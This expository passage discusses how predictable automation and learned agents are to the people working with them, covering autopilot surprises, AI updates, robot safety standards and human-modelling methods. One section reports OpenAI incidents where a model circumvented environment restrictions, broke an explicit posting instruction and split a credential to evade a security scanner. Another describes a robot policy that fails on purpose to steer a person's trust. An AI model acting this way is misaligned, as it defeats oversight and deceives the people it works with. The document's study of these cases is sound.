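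By then, the crew's understanding of the system may be wrong, though nothing has surprised them yet. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's strange behaviour rather than from the displays. The aircraft might, for instance, fly through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. If it is descending at 1,500 feet a minute and the crew takes 20 seconds to notice that it has passed that altitude, it will be 500 feet too low when they begin to correct it.

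Woods and Sarter found that the risk of such surprises is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction;
- its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations;
- it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

All three apply to the lamp robot, which acts without instructions, relies on values the worker cannot see and receives no reward for showing her what it will do next. She is worse off than a pilot in one respect, because engineers can document an autopilot's modes, whereas a learned policy may switch between behaviours at thresholds that nobody has identified.

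Pilots' experience also shows why most surprises do not end in accidents. Breakdowns in coordination between crews and automation are easy to find in simulator studies. In ordinary flights they happen occasionally, usually without serious consequences, and they contribute to only a small number of near misses and accidents. Crews learn where the automation is likely to cause trouble and work around it. An accident usually happens only when several other things go wrong, such as fatigue, poor teamwork, unusual flight conditions or a late transfer of control.

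Woods and Sarter call the resulting sequence a *going sour* accident. It begins with a seemingly minor event that the crew could recover from, but misunderstandings and small errors make the situation steadily worse. In some cases the automation flies a working aircraft into the ground while the crew supervises it.

Designers sometimes responded to these autopilot surprises by saying that the system had "performed as designed". That may be true, but the design may still have been unsafe for the people who had to use it. Similarly, showing that a trained agent maximised its reward does not show that the reward covered everything that mattered. The autopilots followed programmed rules, so such surprises can occur without reinforcement learning or an optimal policy.

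Woods and Sarter also reject the idea that the only options are to blame the pilot or remove the automation. They recommend simpler modes, better training and displays that show what the system will do next. They give the moving map as a good example, because it shows pilots at a glance where the aircraft is heading.

### When a better adviser makes the team worse

A person who understands a machine well may no longer understand it after its developer improves it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the system now makes some errors on elderly patients. She has no reason to start checking those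 predictions, so she may make worse decisions than before.

To test this, the researchers hired online workers to play a game with an AI adviser called Marvin. Workers judged whether objects were defective, and Marvin recommended an answer for each one. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Workers could also choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when it was wrong, for example whenever an object was both blue and square.

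After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small ones. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously gotten right.

The payoffs show how much a new pattern of errors could matter. In this calculation, Marvin is wrong about 20 of 100 objects before the update and 15 after it. In the last row, none of those 15 were among the original 20.

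| Situation | Worker keeps her old rule | Worker knows the current errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| After, with only old errors | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| After, with only new errors | $0.20 | $3.40 |

In the last case, she rejects 20 recommendations that are now correct and accepts 80, of which 15 are wrong. She earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20. A newcomer who accepted everything would earn $1.00. The experienced worker does worse because she relies on what she learned from the old version.

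In the experiment, workers performed worse after an update that introduced new errors than they would have with the original, less accurate Marvin. Updates that introduced no new errors improved performance. The workers gradually learned the new pattern, so most of the harm came while they were relearning. In a hospital, that period could include serious mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right. In the last row of the table, it is 65/80, or 81%. They also calculated it for real data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, training the old system on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000.

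The replacements were trained on more data and ranked cases by risk more accurately in all six comparisons, but they also made new errors. Their compatibility, the share of cases the old program got right that the new one also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. At the lowest score, the new program was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

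total loss = L + λ · D

L measures how wrong the new program is on a case. D equals L if the old program got that case right, and zero otherwise. With λ = 1, a new error counts twice as much as an equally bad error that the old program also made. Developers could generally gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains required larger losses. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting updates to individual users, since each person relies on the system in different cases.

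Marvin was a scripted adviser, and the researchers trained the other programs on labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning. None of the programs was perfect, but the updates came closer to the objective developers usually pursue. The team also needed its human member to be able to anticipate the program's errors.

The same problem could arise whenever a designer retrains a reinforcement learning agent, because an ordinary reward has no term for behaving like the previous version. It could arise even if retraining doesn't improve the agent. With a discount factor of 0.5, the lamp robot got exactly the same return from using the bench shade as from using the rack. Retraining could switch it from always using one to always using the other without changing its score, and the worker would discover the switch when the arm moved towards her.

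### Software agents that do more than someone asked

With software agents, how long people have to recover depends more on whether anyone is watching than on reflexes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions by a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given it limited, monitored access inside the company.

In one test, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in fewer steps. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the challenge's rules asked entrants to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its working environment, where earlier models had given up, and then made the public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and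 used it.

In another case, the model had to solve a problem and discovered that other systems had submitted private solutions. It tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked an access credential, the model split the credential into two parts to get it past the scanner.

Users' unstated assumptions explain these cases only in part. Someone who asks for a solution usually assumes that the agent will not take it from somebody else and may not think to say so. But the scanner was an explicit barrier, and the instruction to post only to Slack was explicit too. In the Slack case, the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, though it does not claim that this caused the public submission.

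An instruction that is clear to a person may have counted for little in an agent's training. If training rewards completed tasks and rarely penalises broken instructions, the agent may learn to ignore instructions that make a task harder to complete. We don't know whether this happened here. The post does not say whether OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, and nothing in it shows that the model's actions were optimal for any objective.

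Surprises are more dangerous when an agent is persistent. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting around a restriction, an agent that stops after three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, while one that makes 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. Someone who has repeatedly watched the first agent give up may reasonably conclude that the restriction works, and wrongly expect it to stop a more persistent successor.

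OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better and gave users more ways to inspect the model's work. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, so the user has time to intervene. In its assessment of its own system, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

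### What robot safety standards require

Safety engineers cannot rely on a worker who shares a workbench with a robot to foresee its every movement. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the program for the task. Both parts now include requirements for robots working alongside people, which were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

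ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2 because only a complete application can be safe for collaboration. A weak, slow arm can still injure someone if it is carrying a hot metal bolt, but it would pose much less risk carrying a box of tissues.

IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, lists three types of collaboration that the standard covers. In *hand-guided control*, the operator directs the robot by hand. *Speed and separation monitoring* controls the robot's speed and its distance from people. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike.

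A simplified calculation shows how a separation distance works. Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while it moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to detect her and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. During those 0.4 seconds, she covers 0.64 metres, while the arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. The arm must begin to respond while she is at least 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors.

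This calculation assumes that she keeps walking and does nothing to protect herself, so the distance is the same whether or not she can predict what the robot will do. The protection works equally well for a programmed robot and for one following an optimal learned policy, provided that the policy cannot override the safety system. A force limit has the same advantage, but neither measure makes the robot easier to work with.

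Some of the standard's other requirements do concern what people know or expect. Part 2 has clauses on unexpected start-up, status indicators and warning devices, and transitions in collaborative applications. According to the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Part 1 calls for a lockable mode selector with clearly identifiable positions, each allowing only one mode. The selector addresses the kind of confusion that pilots experienced, but a learned policy can switch abruptly between two behaviours while the selector stays on "automatic". No clause in Part 2 specifically covers whether workers can anticipate a robot's ordinary movements, or policies learned by reinforcement.

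BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, describes following the standard as one voluntary way to meet the essential requirements of the European Union's Machinery Directive, so doing so is not in itself a legal duty in Europe. European standards bodies must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

Part 2 applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the operators are working adults. It does not cover medical robots, consumer products or service robots in places open to the public. A delivery robot in a shopping centre therefore falls outside it, even though the people walking past have had no training and no chance to learn how the robot moves.

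## Does it help to reward predictability or to model the person?

Speed limits and separation distances protect a worker from movements she doesn't expect, but they don't make those movements easier to predict. A designer could try to do that during training. The lamp robot stopped giving warnings because its practice partner never looked up, and many other surprises at the bench also came from something missing in the reward or the training. So perhaps optimal agents are unpredictable because designers set them the wrong problem, and not by nature.

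### The argument from a complete reward

Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return for its reward, environment and partner.
2. Confusing a colleague has costs, such as lost time, injuries and stress, and a designer can count all of them in the reward.
3. The training partner can react to the agent as people do, so that confusing behaviour leads to those costs during training.
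4. The optimal policy will therefore avoid confusing people whenever that costs less than the confusion.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 4 follows from the other three, but step 4 is weaker than it seems. Suppose an unexpected movement earns the robot 1 point more than the expected one, and the penalty for confusing the worker is 0.6 points. The optimal robot makes the unexpected movement and gains 0.4 points. It would make the expected movement only if the penalty were more than 1 point. The robot's predictability therefore depends on the penalty the designer chose, and the worker might have chosen a higher one.

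Steps 2 and 3 overlap. If the simulated worker fumbles a lamp whenever the robot startles her, a reward that counts only lamps already penalizes startling her. The reward needs a separate term only for harms that don't reduce output, like the stress people felt beside the proactive robot at the dish rack. Some researchers have added predictability to the reward, and others have trained or planned with a more realistic model of a person.

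### Rewarding a low entropy rate

Jarne Ornia and colleagues took the first approach. Their method, *Predictability-Aware RL*, maximises

expected return − k · h

where h is the entropy rate and k sets how much predictability matters. To find h, start with the uncertainty about what follows a single state *x*:

l(x) = −Σ P(y | x) · ln P(y | x)

The sum runs over every possible next state *y*. l is 0 when the next state is certain and ln 4, or about 1.39, when four next states are equally likely. The entropy rate is the long-run average of l over the states the agent visits.

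The robot at the lamp bench might have two routes to the rack. One passes the worker, whose movements make four results equally likely, and earns an average of 1 point per trip. The other runs behind the bench and always ends the same way, but is longer and earns 0.8 points. If the designer scores each route by its average reward per trip minus k times its average uncertainty per trip, the first route scores 1 − 1.39k and the second scores 0.8. The robot takes the longer route once k exceeds 0.144.

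Ordinary learning algorithms need a reward that depends only on the state and the action. The uncertainty l depends on the whole policy, because it mixes the results of every action the agent might take. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a substitute, the uncertainty that remains once the action is known:

s(x, a) = −Σ P(y | x, a) · ln P(y | x, a)

They prove that some deterministic policy minimises the average of this substitute, and that any deterministic policy that does so also minimises the true entropy rate. The proof requires a deterministic policy. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between two actions, each with a different, guaranteed result, an observer faces an uncertainty of ln 2, or about 0.69, but the substitute is 0 for both actions. So the substitute steers the agent away from uncertain surroundings but does not penalise it for choosing actions at random.

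The agent doesn't know the probabilities at first, so a network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The penalty is the logarithm of the network's squared error. If the network's prediction is typically off by 5 centimetres after one action and by 1 centimetre after another, the first action's penalty is higher by ln 25, or about 3.2, before multiplying by k.

In simulated walking tasks, the movements of agents trained this way stayed much closer together from run to run. The researchers also trained agents to drive on a crowded simulated highway, with a reward for keeping to a desired speed and a penalty for collisions. The ordinary agent in this table used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. (With continuous quantities such as speed, entropy can be negative. Lower still means more predictable.)

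| Agent | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.88 | 24.4 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.6 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.6 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.6 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

The predictable agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. At k = 0.5, the agent's reward per step fell from 0.77 to 0.71 because it earned less for speed. But its episodes lasted longer, probably because it crashed less often, so its total reward rose by 11%.

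The higher total means that the ordinary agent was not optimal, as with the two-legged walker whose return rose when it shook less. The highway test therefore doesn't show how much return an optimal agent would lose by being predictable.

In the roundabout test, however, predictable agents kept up a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty and driving fast got them through it sooner. One agent, with an entropy rate of −2.13, averaged a speed of 3.75 and earned a reward of 17.99. A less predictable agent, with an entropy rate of −0.23, averaged 2.80 and earned 29.26.

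### Predictable to whom?

A car that enters a roundabout at the same high speed every time is easy to predict from past data, but a driver waiting to join may expect it to slow down, as most cars do.

The entropy rate also includes uncertainty that comes from other people. The worker is the main source of unpredictability at the lamp bench, so the robot can lower its entropy rate by keeping away from her, as it did when it took the longer route. That may be safer, but if the robot's job is to hand her parts, the penalty discourages it from giving the help she needs.

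In this method, the agent's own network makes the forecasts from the agent's state and chosen action. The worker sees much less, so a robot could have an entropy rate of zero by the network's estimate and still surprise her, as it did with the motor temperature. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that the entropy rate is much harder to estimate when the agent itself sees only part of the state, and they leave that case for later work. They also acknowledge that avoiding uncertainty may keep an agent from learning the best behaviour.

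The other road users in the driving tests were programs, so the results don't show whether people would find these cars easier to anticipate. Explicable Policy Search comes closer to what a colleague means by predictable because it scores behaviour by what people say they expected, though the designer has to ask them first.

### A robot that keeps track of trust

The other approach keeps the reward the same and gives the agent a better model of the person. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) does this for a robot arm that clears a table with someone's help. It treats the person's trust as a part of the state that the robot cannot see, which makes the task a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7 and updates the probabilities after watching what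 the person does.

The table holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or move the object herself.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The model assumes that she leaves the robot alone with probability

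1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b · (reward for success) + (1 − b) · (reward for failure)

Here *b* is her belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with her trust. At b = 0.6, v is −1.8 for the glass, so she leaves the robot alone with it only 14% of the time. At b = 0.9, v is 1.8 and she leaves it alone 86% of the time. If the robot never drops anything, reaching for the glass is worth 0.43 points in the first case and 2.57 in the second, so the robot does better if it earns her trust first.

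Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people to learn how trust rises and falls. The participants watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust, and failures lowered it, with a steeper drop when trust was high. A model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored it, because people varied widely.

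They then compared two robots, with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory. One ignored trust and went for the glass first, since it was worth the most. The other started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Teams with the second robot scored significantly higher in both experiments. In the laboratory, people stepped in 71% less often for the glass with the second robot, and never for the can. Online, they stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can.

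These results support the argument from a complete reward. The reward counted only objects and breakages, and nobody told the robot to be considerate. It started with easy jobs because its model of the person roughly matched how real people react.

Average trust developed similarly in both groups, so the benefit came from having trust at the right moment. People rated their trust by answering four questions, including one about how well they could predict the robot from moment to moment. The researchers combined the answers into a single score, which doesn't show whether the second robot was easier to predict.

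### Failing on purpose

In both experiments with the finished robots, the arm always succeeded. Chen and colleagues also calculated what it should do if it dropped the glass nine times in ten. Letting it move the glass would then score an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the team does better if the person steps in.

In the first version, the robot reached for the glass at the start, when people trusted it least. The researchers then allowed it to fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot began with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If she stepped in, her trust was already low, so the robot had no need to reduce it. If she left the robot alone, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would step in when it reached for the glass.

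Giving up three bottles sacrifices only 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes her at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, it would have to make her at least 38 percentage points more likely to do so.

This happened only in simulated runs of the learned model, and no participant saw the robot fail on purpose. Over 10,000 runs, the policy averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for a policy that tried to maximise trust. Maximising trust can therefore lower the score when trust is undeserved, though the difference here was modest.

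A correct model of the person can therefore produce new surprises. Someone who has watched the robot move a can without trouble sees it fail with three bottles in a row. She is right to become cautious about the glass, but she does so for the wrong reason, and she now underestimates how well the robot handles bottles. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number, so their model cannot represent these two effects separately.

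A defender of the argument could reply that this problem was incomplete too. The reward contained no penalty for misleading anyone, and the arm could not speak, as the researchers point out. A robot that could say "I often drop glasses" would get the same result without losing a bottle. This is fair, but few designers would think to penalise deliberate clumsiness before seeing a robot plan it.

The model of the person is also incomplete, because Chen and colleagues assume that people judge the robot mainly by its apparent ability and don't expect it to deceive them. A worker who noticed that the robot fails with bottles only before a fragile job would stop treating those failures as evidence of its ability, and the policy would no longer be optimal with her.

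### Partners who read intentions

The robot with the bottles modelled how much the person trusted it. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) modelled what the person thinks the agent is trying to do. In their example, a person and an agent need an extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. If the agent expects the person to take the nearer tool regardless of what the agent does, it fetches the distant one, and the job takes 12 steps. If the person watches where the agent goes and adjusts, the agent can head for the nearer tool and leave the other to the person, and the job takes 9 steps.

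The experiments used an 8 × 8 grid where a person and an agent each choose between a star and a triangle and earn points only if they reach the same shape. The researchers first recorded 190 people playing and trained a network to imitate them. The network predicted 79% of people's moves in new games. A shortest-path model predicted only 45%, which is evidence against modeling human partners as moving efficiently.

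A second model describes how a person infers the agent's goal from its moves. It assumes she expects the agent to move as people do and updates her beliefs accordingly. For example, suppose people heading for the star step left 60% of the time, and people heading for the triangle step left 30% of the time. If she starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely, then after seeing the agent step left twice, she will think there is an 80% chance it is heading for the star (0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09)).

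The researchers showed 300 people short sequences of an agent's moves and asked them to name the agent's goal. People were right about 55 to 60% of the time when the agent took the shortest path or copied human play, which was barely better than guessing. When the training reward included a bonus for revealing the goal to this model, accuracy rose above 70%.

In the main experiment, 400 people played 30 games each with one of five agents. The agent that had trained with the belief model as its partner earned significantly more than all the others, including two trained with diverse partners. Its advantage depends on the partner, as simulations showed:

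| Simulated partner | Agent trained with imitations | Agent trained with the belief model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people, ignores the agent's intentions | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Infers the agent's intentions | 0.657 | 0.768 |

The belief-aware agent loses about 9% with a partner who pays no attention, because the partner misses its signals. By these figures, it is the better choice if more than about a third of partners try to infer its intentions, and the result with real people suggests that enough of them do.

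This is good evidence for step 3 of the argument, because a better model of the partner raised the team's score with real people. But the model treats people's habits as fixed, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can change after long exposure to an agent. They also acknowledge that the same methods could help someone build a system that exploits people's expectations to deceive them.

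### Predicting the person without being predictable

An agent can model a person well without becoming any easier for her to predict. In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to share nine jobs with a simulated person in a maze. The agent estimates how likely she is to be heading for each job, and chooses its moves using these estimates, their positions and the list of finished jobs.

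The estimate can change quickly. A person in this model steps in the best direction with probability 0.925 and in each other direction with probability 0.025. If two equally likely jobs remain, one to the left and one to the right, one step left raises the probability of the left-hand job from 50% to 97%. If she then steps right, perhaps to pick up a dropped screw, it falls back to 50%. An agent that leaves her job to her and takes the other could change course twice in two steps, and she would have to work out why.

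The agent earned 775.21 points on average, against 768.54 for the best alternative method. Surprisingly little of this depended on knowing what the person intended:

| What the agent knows about her intention | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Her true intention | 776.07 |
| Its own estimate | 775.21 |
| Nothing | 773.42 |

Each step lowers the score by 2 points, and the estimate raised it by less than that compared with knowing nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute the agent's success to training across many degrees of uncertainty. Their simulated person tracks which jobs are finished but never predicts what the agent will do next, so the agent has no reason to make its intentions clear.

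A language model can also be "partner-aware" without being easy to anticipate. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) uses the term to mean weighing a partner's suggestions instead of following them blindly. One of its tasks is a logic puzzle with the cards U, S, 8 and 9, where the group must test whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn are U and 9, so a good collaborator should refuse if the partner suggests turning 8.

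In one study, researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for depending on its partner's suggestions. The penalty grows with the difference between how likely the model is to write a reply normally and how likely it would be to write the same reply if told that the suggestion could not help. This teaches the model to rely on reasons that hold up without the suggestion. The model could not tell good suggestions from bad ones when the penalty was too small, and it neglected the task when the penalty was too large.

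The resulting agent scored 0.88 for accuracy on the card task, against 0.82 for the best alternative. The partner making suggestions was another language model, GPT-4o, with fixed instructions. A person might react differently when an agent rejects her advice, as the Hanabi players did when they felt their hints had been ignored. The training reward does not account for how she sees the refusal.

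### Advice that people may ignore

Agents that only give advice face the reverse problem, because the person may not follow it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that the best plan for the task can then be bad advice. In its example, a user who goes left earns 0.5 and the task ends. If she goes right, she must choose again, and earns 1 for going right a second time or loses 1 for going left. Without help, she chooses the safe 0.5.

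An assistant that knows the best plan says "right" both times. If she follows each suggestion with probability α, and otherwise goes left at the first choice and picks at random at the second, her expected return is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

At α = 0.8 this is 0.74, so the advice helps. At α = 0.25 it is 0.44, less than she would have earned alone, because the assistant sometimes leads her to the risky choice and then fails to get her through it. Below α = 0.5, the assistant should tell her to go left.

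An assistant that expects users to ignore some of its advice gives advice that would look like a mistake to an expert who always follows instructions. In simulations, Dieckow and Murena's assistant estimated each user's habits from her responses. When users rarely accepted advice, it did significantly better than an assistant that always suggested the best plan. Performance dropped most when an assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would follow its advice.

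In another simulation, users became less willing to accept advice over time, and the assistant could choose to say nothing. It learned to save its suggestions for critical moments. A real user would have to work out whether silence meant that all was well or that the assistant was holding back advice until a more critical moment. The experiments used only simulated users, so they don't show how people would interpret the silence.

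### Policies that people can edit

Even a partner model built from human data can miss what a particular person does. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues tested an agent from the 2019 Overcooked experiment that had trained with imitations of people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the researchers passed ingredients across the middle counter, which saves walking and which they consider the strategy people prefer. The agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing. When the person adopted the agent's habit of working separately, the team scored 40.

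Their solution was to let people rewrite the agent's policy. They trained an agent whose policy is a small decision tree that checks conditions, such as whether a pot is full, and chooses actions, such as fetching an onion. After each round, the person could change the conditions, the actions and their probabilities on a screen. This differs from McDonald and Gonzalez's Behavior Shaping, which lets people adjust what an agent is rewarded for.

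Before anyone edited them, the readable tree policies earned an average of 315 in one kitchen and 171 in another. These averages were 22% and 42% lower than the 403 and 295 earned by neural networks, although the two kinds of agent also trained differently. The trees also weren't fully predictable. Each branch ended in a set of probabilities for different actions, because trees with one fixed action per branch did not learn to perform as well.

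Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four rounds in both kitchens. One group edited the tree. A second group's agent retrained itself for five minutes between rounds, and its members could see the result. A third group saw a tree that never changed, a fourth played with the same tree but never saw it, and the last played with a neural network.

In the first kitchen, where a barrier forces the cooks to pass things to each other, the neural network beat all four groups with trees. In the second, where cooperation is optional, people who edited their agent did significantly better than the other groups with trees and improved over the rounds. The neural network's lead over them was not significant in this kitchen. Seeing the tree without being able to change it did not measurably improve the score.

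With only ten people per group, these comparisons can reliably detect only large differences. Editing also suited some people better than others. Those familiar with decision trees improved more in the second kitchen, and ratings of the editor's ease of use varied widely. No group in that kitchen, with either learned or edited policies, came close to the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs earned by sharing ingredients.

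### What each method costs and needs to know

The figures come from different tasks and are not directly comparable, but they show where each method pays for its benefits.

| Method | What it needs to know about the person | Effect on task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty (Jarne Ornia and colleagues) | Nothing | On the highway, 8% less per step but 11% more per episode at k = 0.5 |
| Trust model (Chen and colleagues) | How trust changes and when she steps in | Higher with people |
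| Belief model (Yu and colleagues) | How people move and how they read an agent's moves | Higher with people, 9% lower with simulated partners who ignore intentions |
| Intention estimate (Lin and colleagues) | How sensibly she moves and chooses jobs | About 1% higher in simulation |
| Allowance for ignored advice (Dieckow and Murena) | How often she accepts advice, and what she does otherwise | Higher in simulation, mainly when she rarely listens |
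| Weighing suggestions (Nath and Krishnaswamy) | Nothing about her as an individual | Higher with a language model as partner |
| Editable tree (Paleja and colleagues) | Nothing beforehand, because she supplies it | 22% to 42% lower before editing |

Modelling the person usually raised the reward, because the person affects the result and an agent that ignores this is solving an easier problem than the real one. The risk is that the model is wrong, as it was for the partner who ignored intentions and the user who listened less than the assistant assumed. The entropy penalty and the editable tree avoid that risk, but the penalty may not match what the person finds predictable, and the tree requires the person to do some of the designer's work.

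Step 3 of the argument also requires more than a one-off study of how people react. Chen and colleagues learned about trust from people watching a robot that worked in a fixed or random order. None of those people had met a robot that chose its failures to influence them. An agent trained on such data will behave in new ways, and people will react in ways the data don't cover. The designer would have to collect reactions to the new agent, retrain it and repeat the process until neither the agent nor people's reactions changed much. The worker would have to adjust to a different robot each time.
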